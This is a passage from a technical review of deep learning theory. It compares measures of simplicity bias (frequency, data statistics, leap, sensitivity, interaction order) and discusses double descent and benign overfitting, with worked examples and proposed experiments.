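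Most random settings of a network's weights produce fairly simple functions, so the bias exists before training begins. During training, networks learn simple functions before complex ones. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes work by Kalimeris and others, who found that a linear classifier can explain most of the predictions a highly nonlinear network makes early in training.

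### Low frequencies

One measure of simplicity is frequency, meaning how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. A network's response to an image has high frequencies if a small change to one pixel can change the output a great deal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish this from the frequencies within an image, such as the high frequencies in a sharp edge.

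Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles per interval, in steps of 5. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Rahaman and colleagues call this spectral bias. Random changes to the trained weights also disturbed the high-frequency waves more than the low-frequency ones, just as noise in the weights disturbs high-order interactions more than low-order ones.

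One explanation for why ReLU networks learn low-frequency components first starts from the shape of the functions they compute, which consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. The high-frequency components of these functions are small, and changing the weights affects them less than it affects the low-frequency components. Each training step therefore removes less of the high-frequency error.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, derive a similar result from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. They prove that training splits the error into separate components, each of which shrinks at its own rate. In the simplest case, with a very wide network and squared error, the share of a component that remains after training time t is

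e^(−λt),

where λ is the component's eigenvalue. At t = 5, 0.7% of a component with λ = 1 remains, compared with 95% of a component with λ = 0.01. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother components have larger eigenvalues. Researchers can calculate these values before training starts.

Rahaman and colleagues also linked frequency to overfitting. They added a wave of known frequency to the labels of MNIST images and measured the loss on other images with correct labels. With high-frequency noise, this loss fell while the network learned to tell the digits apart, then rose as it fitted the noise. With low-frequency noise, the network fitted the noise from the start and its lowest loss was higher, which shows that a simple pattern can also be wrong. The high-frequency result resembles the group's account of overfitting, with the advantage that the researchers knew exactly which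 part of the target was noise.

Images have too many dimensions for a full Fourier analysis, so Xu and colleagues used two simpler methods. They analyzed frequencies along a single direction in the space of images, and they separated low from high frequencies by averaging the outputs over similar images. With both methods, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 learned low frequencies first. Low frequencies dominate in these datasets, and Xu and colleagues say this is why networks generalize well on them. They expect networks to generalize badly on parity, where high frequencies dominate.

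The sequence has exceptions. Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, studied small ReLU networks on a sphere and concluded that the principle is a tendency and not a rule. High-frequency error can fall faster if there is much more of it. Suppose a low-frequency error of 1 shrinks at a rate of 1 and a high-frequency error of 20 shrinks at a rate of 0.1. The high-frequency error initially falls twice as fast in absolute terms. (Zhai's formula for the frequencies in a single neuron is wrong at degree 3, where it gives a positive value although the integral is zero, but this kind of exception does not depend on it.)

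### Low-order statistics of the data

Distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely first on simple statistics of their training data. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the covariance of two pixels is a second-order statistic. Higher-order statistics involve more pixels and capture structure such as edges and shapes.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained separate ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it. For the crudest imitation, they drew the images in each class from a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality. They tested each network on real CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on the crudest imitation matched the one trained on real images for about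 50 steps. With the better imitations, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed this design by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. They edited images of one class to match the means and covariances of another. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the other class, compared with 10% expected by chance. This share fell later in training, as the networks came to rely on higher-order statistics.

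They found a related pattern in the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated random text with the correct frequencies of single tokens (words or word fragments), and other random text with the correct frequencies of adjacent pairs. The models' loss reached its low point earlier on the single-token text than on the pair text. Both losses then rose until about training step 1,000. In the larger models they later fell again, probably because these models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens.

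Ricci, Merger and Goldt found the same sequence in a classifier trained to distinguish cotton from lace textures (*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, 2026). An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In textures that look alike everywhere, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry all the higher-order information. Early in training, the classifier did about as well on images whose phases had been swapped between the two classes as it did on the originals. It did worse on the swapped images later, once it had learned to use phases.

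They also calculated how many examples a single neuron needs to detect a pattern in the phases. If the pixels are uncorrelated, it needs more than about N³ examples for N pixels, or nearly 17 million for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. If the amplitudes decline with frequency as they do in natural images, the number needed can grow almost in proportion to N, even though the amplitudes do not help distinguish the classes. The order of a statistic therefore does not by itself determine how hard it is to learn.

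The order of the statistics a network uses can also change independently of the order of its interactions. Refinetti and colleagues illustrate distributional bias with a single neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. Early in training, the line depends only on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics. But throughout training, the neuron's output before the nonlinearity is a weighted sum of the inputs, so every interaction in it has order 1.

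### Terms that a network learns in steps

For inputs made of bits, theorists usually measure complexity by degree. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the product of several bits gives their parity. Any function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products, called its Fourier expansion. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, showed that high-degree products are easier to learn when the function also contains suitable lower-degree ones. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) restates their definition. In a staircase function, every product of two or more bits contains another product in the function with exactly one bit fewer. An example is

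z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Once a network has found z₁, it needs to find only one more bit to learn z₁z₂, and so on. If the function is z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone, the network has to find all four bits at once.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalize this idea with a measure called the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that a network needs about d^(L−1) steps of SGD to learn a function with leap L on d input bits, or about d steps if L is 1, with exceptions for functions with special coefficients. They have proved a version of the conjecture for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified form of SGD.

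The leap and the order of interactions lead to different results for these two functions. The table includes only AND interactions, computed on an input of four +1s with masked variables set to −1. The step counts omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Function | Leap | Steps for d = 100 | Strength at orders 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase with four bits | 1 | 100 | 4, 16, 24, 16 | 2.9 |
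| Product of the same four bits | 4 | 1,000,000 | 8, 24, 32, 16 | 2.7 |

Both functions have the same effect at order 4, and the staircase has the slightly higher average order. Yet the theory predicts that a network learns the staircase thousands of times faster, because learning its simpler parts helps the network learn the harder ones.

Abbe and his coauthors tested the prediction on 100-bit inputs, using products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the previous one. A network with 300 neurons learned the products one after another, with a long plateau in the error before each new one. A network learning a staircase builds on what it has already learned and, unlike in the "detour" that Zhou and colleagues describe, does not have to undo it.

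### Low sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For parity, flipping any bit changes the output, so the sensitivity equals the number of bits. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares low sensitivity to smoothness in a continuous function.

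Several results suggest that transformers favor functions of low sensitivity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be at a very sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. Small weight changes thus easily disrupt functions with high frequencies, high-order interactions or high sensitivity. Training has to find a precise combination of weights before the network can compute such functions, which may be why the different measures often give similar learning orders.

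*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has some inputs at which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Functions without such inputs should therefore be practically impossible to learn. One of them is FIRST, which returns the first bit of the input, so flipping that bit always changes the output. But transformers did learn FIRST at practical lengths in the experiments, so a theorem about very long inputs may not predict what transformers learn on shorter ones. FIRST is as simple as possible by interaction order, because its only interaction has order 1.

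### Interactions among words

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) report in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* that transformers trained on text learn interactions among few tokens before interactions among many. Their study is the closest independent test of the growth phase, and they did not use the group's method.

To test this, they needed texts that contain interactions only up to a chosen size. They produced these texts with a simplified transformer trained to fill in missing tokens. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, the attention between two words depends only on their positions, not on what the words are. The network also squares its internal values between layers.

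With one layer, each visible token contributes separately to the score for the missing one. Rende and colleagues call this a two-body interaction, counting the missing token. With two layers, the squaring step multiplies pairs of visible tokens, which allows three-body interactions. Each further layer doubles the possible number of visible tokens in a product, so n layers allow interactions among up to

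2^(n−1) + 1

tokens. The models with two, four and six layers therefore allow interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. (An appendix gives the limit as n + 1, but repeated squaring leads to the formula above.)

They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To make a "clone" of the test set with each model, they took 620 test passages of 128 tokens and replaced the tokens one at a time with the model's predictions, going through every passage 20 times. The three-body clone keeps the stories' vocabulary but loses much of their grammar, as in "He was very hungry lion the with not".

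Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer transformer similar to BERT on the real stories and measured its loss on each clone during training. They also made a clone with a trained BERT-style model, which has no fixed limit on the size of its interactions. The losses on all the clones fell together until about step 6,000 and then separated.

| Clone | Largest interaction | Progress of the loss |
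|---|---|---|
| Two-layer model | 3 tokens | Little improvement after about 10,000 steps |
| Four-layer model | 9 tokens | Levels off after about 30,000 steps |
| Six-layer model | 33 tokens | Still falling at 100,000 steps |
| BERT-style model | No fixed limit | Still falling at 100,000 steps |

They found a similar sequence in BERT with a second dataset, WikiText-103, and in a small GPT-style model that predicts the next token. In the GPT-style model, the loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

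A smaller experiment used artificial sequences whose true interactions were known. Each sequence had 20 tokens from a vocabulary of ten, and every interaction involved four tokens. A simplified model with three layers first reached the lowest loss possible with two-body interactions and stayed there for a while. It then reached the three-body limit, and finally the four-body limit. The layers began to change in reverse order, from the third to the first.

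The equations of gradient descent help explain this sequence. In a two-layer version of the model, the last layer receives the input both directly and through the first layer. If all weights start at zero, the gradient for the first layer is also zero, but the last layer can immediately learn two-body interactions. Once it has learned them, higher-order structure in the data can make zero unstable for the first layer's weights, which then start to grow. The calculation represents each token by a single number and does not predict how long each stage lasts.

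Besides having larger interactions, a six-layer model fits the stories better than a two-layer one, so its clone resembles real text more closely in every respect. The loss on that clone may keep falling for that reason alone. Researchers could check this with several clones that have the same limit on interactions but differ in quality, for example because some of the models were trained for less time. If the limit is what matters, the losses on these clones should level off together.

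The limits are also less exact for the stories than for the artificial sequences. To stabilize training, Rende and colleagues normalized the models' internal values, which divides them by a quantity that depends on many tokens. Because every clone started from real passages, some higher-order structure may also have survived the replacements. The researchers acknowledge this, though they found a similar loss when they went through the passages 70 times instead of 20.

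These many-body interactions describe the probability of whole texts, whatever words the texts contain, while an AND interaction describes a network's output on one text compared with masked versions of it. The missing token also counts towards the size of a many-body interaction but not towards the order of an AND interaction. If masking sets a token's values to zero and the model does not normalize, a three-body model's score for the missing token contains AND interactions of order 2 at most, and the limits for the other clones are 8 and 32. An analysis with ten variables therefore covers little more than the range of the nine-body clone.

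The results support the group's sequence but not the link that Ren and colleagues draw between high-order interactions and overfitting. The interactions that the transformers learned late lowered the loss on clones made from unseen passages, so they were useful beyond the training data. Rende and colleagues did not report the gap between training and test loss, which could have widened meanwhile. Their method also compares texts rather than individual interactions, so it cannot show whether an untrained network has random interactions that training removes.

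### The AND of several bits

A simple function shows where the measures agree and where they differ. The AND of k bits is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. On an input of k ones, with masking to zero, it is a single AND interaction of order k. With the bits written as +1 and −1, its Fourier expansion is

AND = (1 + z₁)(1 + z₂) … (1 + z_k) / 2^k.

Multiplying this out gives a sum of all 2^k products of the bits, each with coefficient 1/2^k. For two bits, the sum is ¼(1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂). A single AND interaction therefore has Fourier terms of every degree from 0 to k. Conversely, parity is a single product in the Fourier expansion but contains AND interactions of every order.

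The table compares AND and parity of ten bits with a function that returns one of those bits. The interactions are again for an input of all ones and exclude OR interactions. The average degree leaves out the constant and weights each product by its squared coefficient.

| Measure | One bit | AND of ten bits | Parity of ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest interaction order | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average interaction order | 1 | 10 | 6.7 |
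| Average Fourier degree | 1 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Leap | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average sensitivity | 1 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Lowest order of statistic that differs between the classes | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The single bit is simpler than parity by every measure, but the measures rank AND differently. AND is the most complex of the three by average interaction order and the simplest by average sensitivity. Its leap is 1 because its expansion includes each bit on its own, and its class means differ because every relevant bit is 1 whenever the answer is 1. A single neuron that sums the ten bits and applies a threshold can compute AND exactly but cannot compute parity.

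AND has low sensitivity because it is almost always 0. Ten random bits are all 1 in only one of 1,024 inputs, so flipping a bit rarely changes the output. A network that always answers 0 is right 99.9% of the time and may take a long time to learn the exception. The leap does not reflect this difficulty, because the theory holds the number of relevant bits fixed while the total number grows. AND could also be an exception to the conjecture because its coefficients are equal.

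The complexity measures disagree partly because most experiments average over inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* notes that sensitivity is polynomially related to Fourier degree and other measures of complexity, but this relation concerns sensitivity at the most sensitive input and the highest Fourier degree. For an AND of 10 variables, both are 10, the same as its interaction order.

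The interaction measure also depends on the input in a way the other measures don't. For the AND of ten bits, if any bit is 0, the output stays 0 however the input is masked, so the function has no interactions. An analysis with AND interactions would therefore find none on nearly every random input, even in a network that computes AND perfectly.

Training networks on both AND and parity, each with four relevant bits among 100, would show which measures best predict the speed of learning. AND is 1 on about 6% of the inputs, which is enough for a network to learn from. Interaction order gives no reason to expect parity to take longer, since both functions have a highest order of 4 and AND has the higher average order. The leap predicts that parity takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Barak and colleagues observed long plateaus when networks learned sparse parity, which suggests that the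 leap's prediction would be more accurate.

### Are untrained networks simple?

The removal phase starts from a network full of random interactions, mostly of medium order, but studies of simplicity bias describe untrained networks as simple. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes two of these studies. Teney and others found that most random weights produce functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. Mingard and others found that the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

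An untrained classifier that returns nearly the same output for every input is simple by most measures, but it can still have salient interactions. The salience threshold scales with the outputs, so even tiny irregularities can count as salient.

The descriptions can still conflict over how the strength of an untrained network's interactions changes with their order. If the network responds smoothly to its inputs, individual interactions should become weaker as their order rises. The group's proof of the spindle instead assumes that they have the same typical size at every order. Researchers could compare the two by varying the initial weights. Mingard and others also found that the simplicity bias weakens, and generalization suffers, when the initial weights put a network in a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Such networks should start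 with stronger high-order interactions, leaving more to be removed in the removal phase.

### When the simplest pattern is the wrong one

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the correct function is simple. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shah and others showed in 2020 that the bias can be so strong that a network relies only on the simplest feature in its data. This makes the network more vulnerable to adversarial changes and new kinds of data, and can also hurt ordinary generalization.

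*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* reports an experiment showing how strong simplicity bias can be. The data contained two useful coordinates and several of pure noise. One useful coordinate separated the classes with a single threshold. The classes formed three alternating slabs along the other, so a network needed two thresholds to separate them. Networks preferred the coordinate with one threshold even when it left a smaller gap between the classes. Interaction order cannot capture this preference, because each pattern involves a single input variable and can therefore produce an interaction of order 1.

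A bias toward simple functions can also mislead a network when its inputs are noisy. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn from randomly altered bits but have to recover the rule for the original ones. The function that predicts best from the altered bits is often less sensitive than the true rule. A network that favors low sensitivity then settles on this simpler function, even though a different learner could in principle recover the true one. LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, also failed on this task, but because they overfitted.

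More data can move a network away from a shortcut. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as the search for the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. A more complex rule is better only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In the earlier gull and sparrow example, the background predicts 95% of the labels, which leaves about 0.29 bits per photograph to describe. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, it becomes the better choice after about 3,500 photographs. Marty and colleagues found that, on a partly artificial benchmark, networks changed features in the same order as ideal compressors.

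If the rule about the birds requires higher-order interactions than the background does, this change would look like the start of overfitting in the group's account, even though the network has learned a more reliable rule. Comparing networks trained on different amounts of data would help distinguish overfitting from this kind of improvement.

### What interactions add

The other measures describe a function or a dataset as a whole. Interactions describe a network's response to a single input, so they can show that a network treats a mislabelled image differently from an ordinary one. Frequency offers no practical equivalent for images, since even Xu and colleagues had to average over many images or consider only one direction. The removal phase also has no close counterpart in the other accounts, which seldom describe what networks lose. Belrose and colleagues come nearest with their finding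 that networks lose some of their early ability to classify images by low-order statistics, but networks acquire that ability during training rather than starting with it.

The link to the loss gap is less distinctive, because Rahaman and colleagues also observed networks that learned a true pattern first and overfitted later. They designed the noise in their experiments to have a high frequency. The group studied more realistic data, but has to infer which interactions are noise.

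The main advantage of the other accounts is that they can make predictions before training. The neural tangent kernel predicts how fast each component of the error shrinks, and the leap gives an approximate number of training steps from the target function alone. The group's noise-based derivation, however, needs the finished network's interactions to reconstruct how the network learned them.

Deng and colleagues' gradient argument for context-size interactions does not explain why the order of AND interactions should rise gradually. A derivation of the growth phase would have to predict when interactions of each order appear, given the data and the network's initial weights. Staircase functions would be a good first case, because researchers can calculate their interactions exactly and already have a prediction for how long each new term takes to learn.

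## Double descent, harmless overfitting and compression

Double descent is a pattern in which a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model gains parameters or trains for longer. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit all its training data. In classical statistics, error first falls because the model becomes flexible enough to learn the real pattern, then rises because it starts to fit noise as well. The second fall is a problem for the interaction account, because its growth phase leads only towards higher-order interactions and more overfitting.

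### Adding parameters

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they trained a simple model on 10,000 MNIST digits. The model computes N random wave-shaped functions of an image and learns only the weight of each function. Below N = 10,000, test error followed the classical U shape. At N = 10,000, the model first fitted every training image, but its predictions on new images were useless. As N rose further, test error fell until it was lower than that of the best small model.

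They found a similar curve in a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The network has ten outputs, so the threshold came at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes. Random forests, which average many decision trees, also showed double descent.

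In linear regression, we can calculate the peak in test error. With as many parameters as examples, usually only one set of weights fits the data exactly, and those weights have to fit the noise too. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) traces the peak to the smallest singular value of the data, which measures how much the training inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. Suppose they vary by only 0.01 in some direction, and the labels contain noise of 0.1 along it. The model then needs a weight of 10 to fit the noise, so its prediction for a new input with a component of 1 in that direction is off by 10.

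With more parameters than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit exactly. Gradient descent that starts near zero picks the one with the smallest norm, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Extra parameters let the model fit the same noise with smaller weights. For n examples, p independent normal features of variance 1 and label noise of variance σ², the noise adds an expected test error of

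σ² · p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and σ² · n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1.

| Features, with 100 examples and σ² = 1 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error from fitted noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The table leaves out the error from signal that the model fails to learn. With 1,000 features, the smallest-norm solution recovers only about a tenth of a signal that is spread evenly across them. The total error therefore becomes low again only if the strongest features carry most of the signal.

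Every entry is proportional to σ², which explains why label noise makes the peak higher. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar dependence for neural networks. It also shows that suitable regularization can remove the peak by controlling the term that would otherwise explode.

### Training for longer

Nakkiran, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern networks, including ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise for up to 4,000 epochs. Test error peaked near the width at which a network could just fit its training set. It could also fall, rise and fall again as a single network trained, which is called epoch-wise double descent. In some cases, training on four times as much data increased test error, because a network that could easily fit the smaller set could only just fit the larger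 one.

To unify these results, they define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Both a wider network and longer training raise this number. They conjecture that test error can get worse when effective model complexity is close to the number of training examples and improves on either side. OpenAI's summary, *deep double descent*, adds that changes in the optimizer, the amount of data or the label noise moved the peak in test error whenever they moved the threshold.

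Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, offer a more specific explanation: some features are informative but slow to learn. Suppose a model has a fast group of features and another that it learns 100 times more slowly. The fast group can remove 4 units of test error but adds 2 once it has also fitted its noise. The slow group removes 1 and adds 0.1. In a linear model, the test error at time t is then

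4e^(−2t) + 2(1 − e^(−t))² + e^(−0.02t) + 0.1(1 − e^(−0.01t))².

| Time | 0 | 1.1 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 5.00 | 2.31 | 2.88 | 2.18 | 2.10 |

The error rises when the fast features fit their noise and falls again when the slow features add useful information, though the model never unlearns the noise. Stephenson and Lee found that epoch-wise double descent requires a critical amount of noise, and that above a second, higher level it is still best to stop early. When they removed the slow features from the input, the second fall in error disappeared and the model generalized worse.

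Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, followed correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. They trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the training labels. The seven-layer network went through three stages:

| Epochs | Training images | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | The network learns only the correct labels | Falls |
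| 100–7,000 | It also learns the wrong labels | Rises |
| 7,000–100,000 | It continues to fit both | Falls again |

By the end of training, the networks with three and five layers fitted both kinds of label about equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time. Fitting all the noise is therefore not enough to cause a second fall.

Kubo and colleagues also compared the networks' average internal activity for correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The two averages became less alike during training, especially in later layers, though the change was smaller in the three-layer network. At about the time the second fall began, one neuron in the second layer of the seven-layer network became far more active than the others. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this neuron helps compress the general pattern into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorize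 wrong labels. They did not test this by removing the neuron, and large activations also appeared late in the two networks without a second fall.

### Whether classical theory already explains it

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that double descent needs no new theory of generalization. He traces the pattern back at least to 1989 and reproduces it with linear models. In his view, a flexible model generalizes well if it has a simplicity bias. Theories based only on whether a model could fit random labels don't account for this bias, but other long-established theories do.

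One such result, the countable hypothesis bound, assigns each possible function h a prior probability P(h) before training. For an error rate between 0 and 1, it guarantees with probability 1 − δ that

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where test error means the expected error on new data. A function with a short description can have a high prior probability. Suppose a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and its function takes 5,000 bits to describe. The bound then guarantees a test error below about 19%, with 95% confidence. Describing ten-class random labels for the same images takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a useless limit above 100%. The bound can therefore distinguish the two networks even if they have the same number of parameters and no training error. For real networks with millions of parameters, Wilson cites a guaranteed error of at most 16.6%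 on CIFAR-10.

Wilson's main example closely resembles the noise-based derivation of the growth phase. He fits a high-degree polynomial and adds a penalty of γ^j · w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of the degree-j term and γ is greater than 1. Ren and colleagues' formula has a penalty of 2^k · σ² · w² for an interaction of order k. In both cases, the model uses complex terms only when simpler ones can't explain the data. Wilson shows that a 150th-degree polynomial with such a penalty can describe simple data sensibly and also fit pure noise. A preference for low orders can thus protect a model from overfitting even when high-order terms are available and the fit is exact.

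The bound does not explain why training finds a function with a short description, and Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions. In November 2026, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reported exact descriptions of the double descent peak for linear regression and similar models, but no complete theory. Double descent may also matter little in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it no longer appears with common methods such as early stopping, and that parameter count is a poor measure of a network's complexity.

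*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) supports the last point. It estimates the number of effective parameters a network uses separately for training and test inputs, and finds that larger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on unseen inputs. Interaction studies should also measure training and test inputs separately, because a network may respond in a complicated way to an image it has memorized and in a simple way to a new one.

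### What happens to interaction order at the peak

Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) made the measurements closest to the group's in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*. They measured a network's average Fourier degree, which weights the degree of each term by its squared coefficient. For the function z₁ + ½z₁z₂z₃, it is (1 × 1 + 3 × ¼) / (1 + ¼) = 1.4. To estimate it for image classifiers, they replaced the pixels with random values of +1 and −1 and measured how much the output changed when they flipped the sign of one.

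As the networks got larger, the average degree rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold and then fell. This happened in random-feature models and two-layer networks trained on MNIST, and in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. In another test, two-layer networks were trained first on random labels and then on the correct ones. The longer they were trained on random labels, the higher their final average degree and test error were.

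These results mostly fit the group's link between high order and overfitting. However, in the theoretical version of the random-feature model, the best regularization removed the peak in test error but not the peak in average degree. Very strong regularization gave a low average degree but poor predictions. Order alone is therefore not a reliable sign of test error.

The order in which a model adds interactions also matters. *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024) studies cluster expansion, which describes materials through interactions among groups of atoms. When the researchers ordered the data and the interaction terms randomly, test error showed ordinary double descent. When they used the order specialists prefer, with all pairs before triplets and all triplets before groups of four, the curve changed shape and the interpolation threshold no longer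 seemed to matter. The damage from overfitting evidently doesn't depend on the number of terms alone, which favours the group's attention to order.

None of these experiments measures interaction order during training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) comes closer by measuring how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its input. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, this sensitivity followed a double descent over the epochs if the network was large enough to fit the data. However, doubling every output would double this sensitivity without changing the share of any interaction order.

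### A prediction for the second improvement

The interaction account does not describe a second improvement. *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025), the first version of He and colleagues' technical report, describes three phases, and in the last one the network learns mainly high-order interactions that do not generalize. He and colleagues attribute the loss gap to such interactions.

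By the time test performance improves again, the training loss is close to zero, so nearly all of the loss gap is test loss. If non-generalizable interactions cause the gap, their strength should rise until the test loss peaks and fall afterwards. If these interactions are mostly high-order, the average order of interactions should also rise and then fall. The account would then need a further phase in which the network removes or weakens what it learned while overfitting.

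The example with fast and slow features suggests an alternative. In it, the test error falls a second time because the model learns something useful, even though all the fitted noise remains. Both groups of features could also consist entirely of order-1 interactions. A second improvement therefore doesn't require a fall in non-generalizable strength or in average order.

No published study appears to have measured AND and OR interactions during epoch-wise double descent. The group's training runs may have been too short to show double descent. Zhang and colleagues trained for 512 epochs in their two-phase paper, whereas the second fall in Kubo's network began after about 7,000. These epoch counts are not directly comparable, because Kubo's team used a different optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.01 for most of the group's networks.

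Kubo's three networks would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could save each network at five points in training and compute interactions for 50 test images, 50 correctly labelled training images and 50 mislabelled ones. At 40 seconds per image, this would take about 25 hours. They could train several baseline networks on other, correctly labelled images to decide which interactions generalize. They should mask the same patches of pixels at every point and report strengths without dividing by the average across orders.

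The mislabelled images need separate treatment. Late in training, the network still gives them their wrong labels, so the effects on such an image must add up to a high score for the wrong class. Non-generalizable strength can't disappear there. On test images, there are three main possibilities after the peak:

| Change on test images | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Non-generalizable strength falls | The network unlearns overfitted interactions or confines them to the images it memorized |
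| Non-generalizable strength stays the same and generalizable strength rises | New useful patterns outweigh the old noise |
| Both stay the same, but non-generalizable effects cancel more completely | Their total strength does not determine how much harm they do |

The three- and five-layer networks are useful controls. A fall in non-generalizable strength would support the prediction much better if it occurred only in the seven-layer network than if it occurred in all three.

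### Harmless overfitting

A model can also fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as one that ignores it. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The review *Deep learning* (2021) therefore uses "overfitting" literally, to mean a closer fit than one should expect, without assuming that predictions get worse.

Peter Bartlett and others proved in 2020 when this happens in linear regression. The data need a few strong directions that carry the signal and very many weak ones that can absorb the noise. If there are k strong directions, M equally weak ones and n examples, the noise adds a test error of about

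σ² · (k/n + n/M),

apart from constant factors. The first part comes from noise in the strong directions and shrinks with more data. The second is small when there are far more weak directions than examples.

To see how the weak directions work, suppose a model has learned the correct rule but must also fit random noise of variance 1 in 1,000 training labels. Each input has 100,000 unrelated weak coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1. The model can memorize one example's noise by giving every weak coordinate a tiny weight with the right sign. On that example, the contributions add up to the noise. On a new input, their signs are random, so they nearly cancel, leaving about 0.003 times the noise. Memorizing all 1,000 examples this way adds only about 0.01 to the test error.

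| | Training loss | Test loss | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correct rule plus memorized noise | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The loss here is squared error, and the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. The loss gap suggests that the second model overfits severely, although its predictions are only 1% worse. The group can reasonably use the gap to measure overfitting if overfitting means fitting noise, but the gap does not show how much the noise harms the predictions.

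This memorization also has the lowest possible order. If an experimenter divides the weak coordinates into ten equal blocks and masks them with zeros, all the interactions have order 1, and each block contributes a tenth of the memorized noise on the training example. On a new input, each block typically contributes only 0.1% of that noise, so these simple interactions are harmless even though they don't generalize.

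The removal test by He and colleagues hardly changed the test loss, which may even show harmless overfitting. If the removed interactions had seriously damaged predictions on new images, removing them should have lowered the test loss. The result fits the view that most of these interactions only help the network reproduce its training labels.

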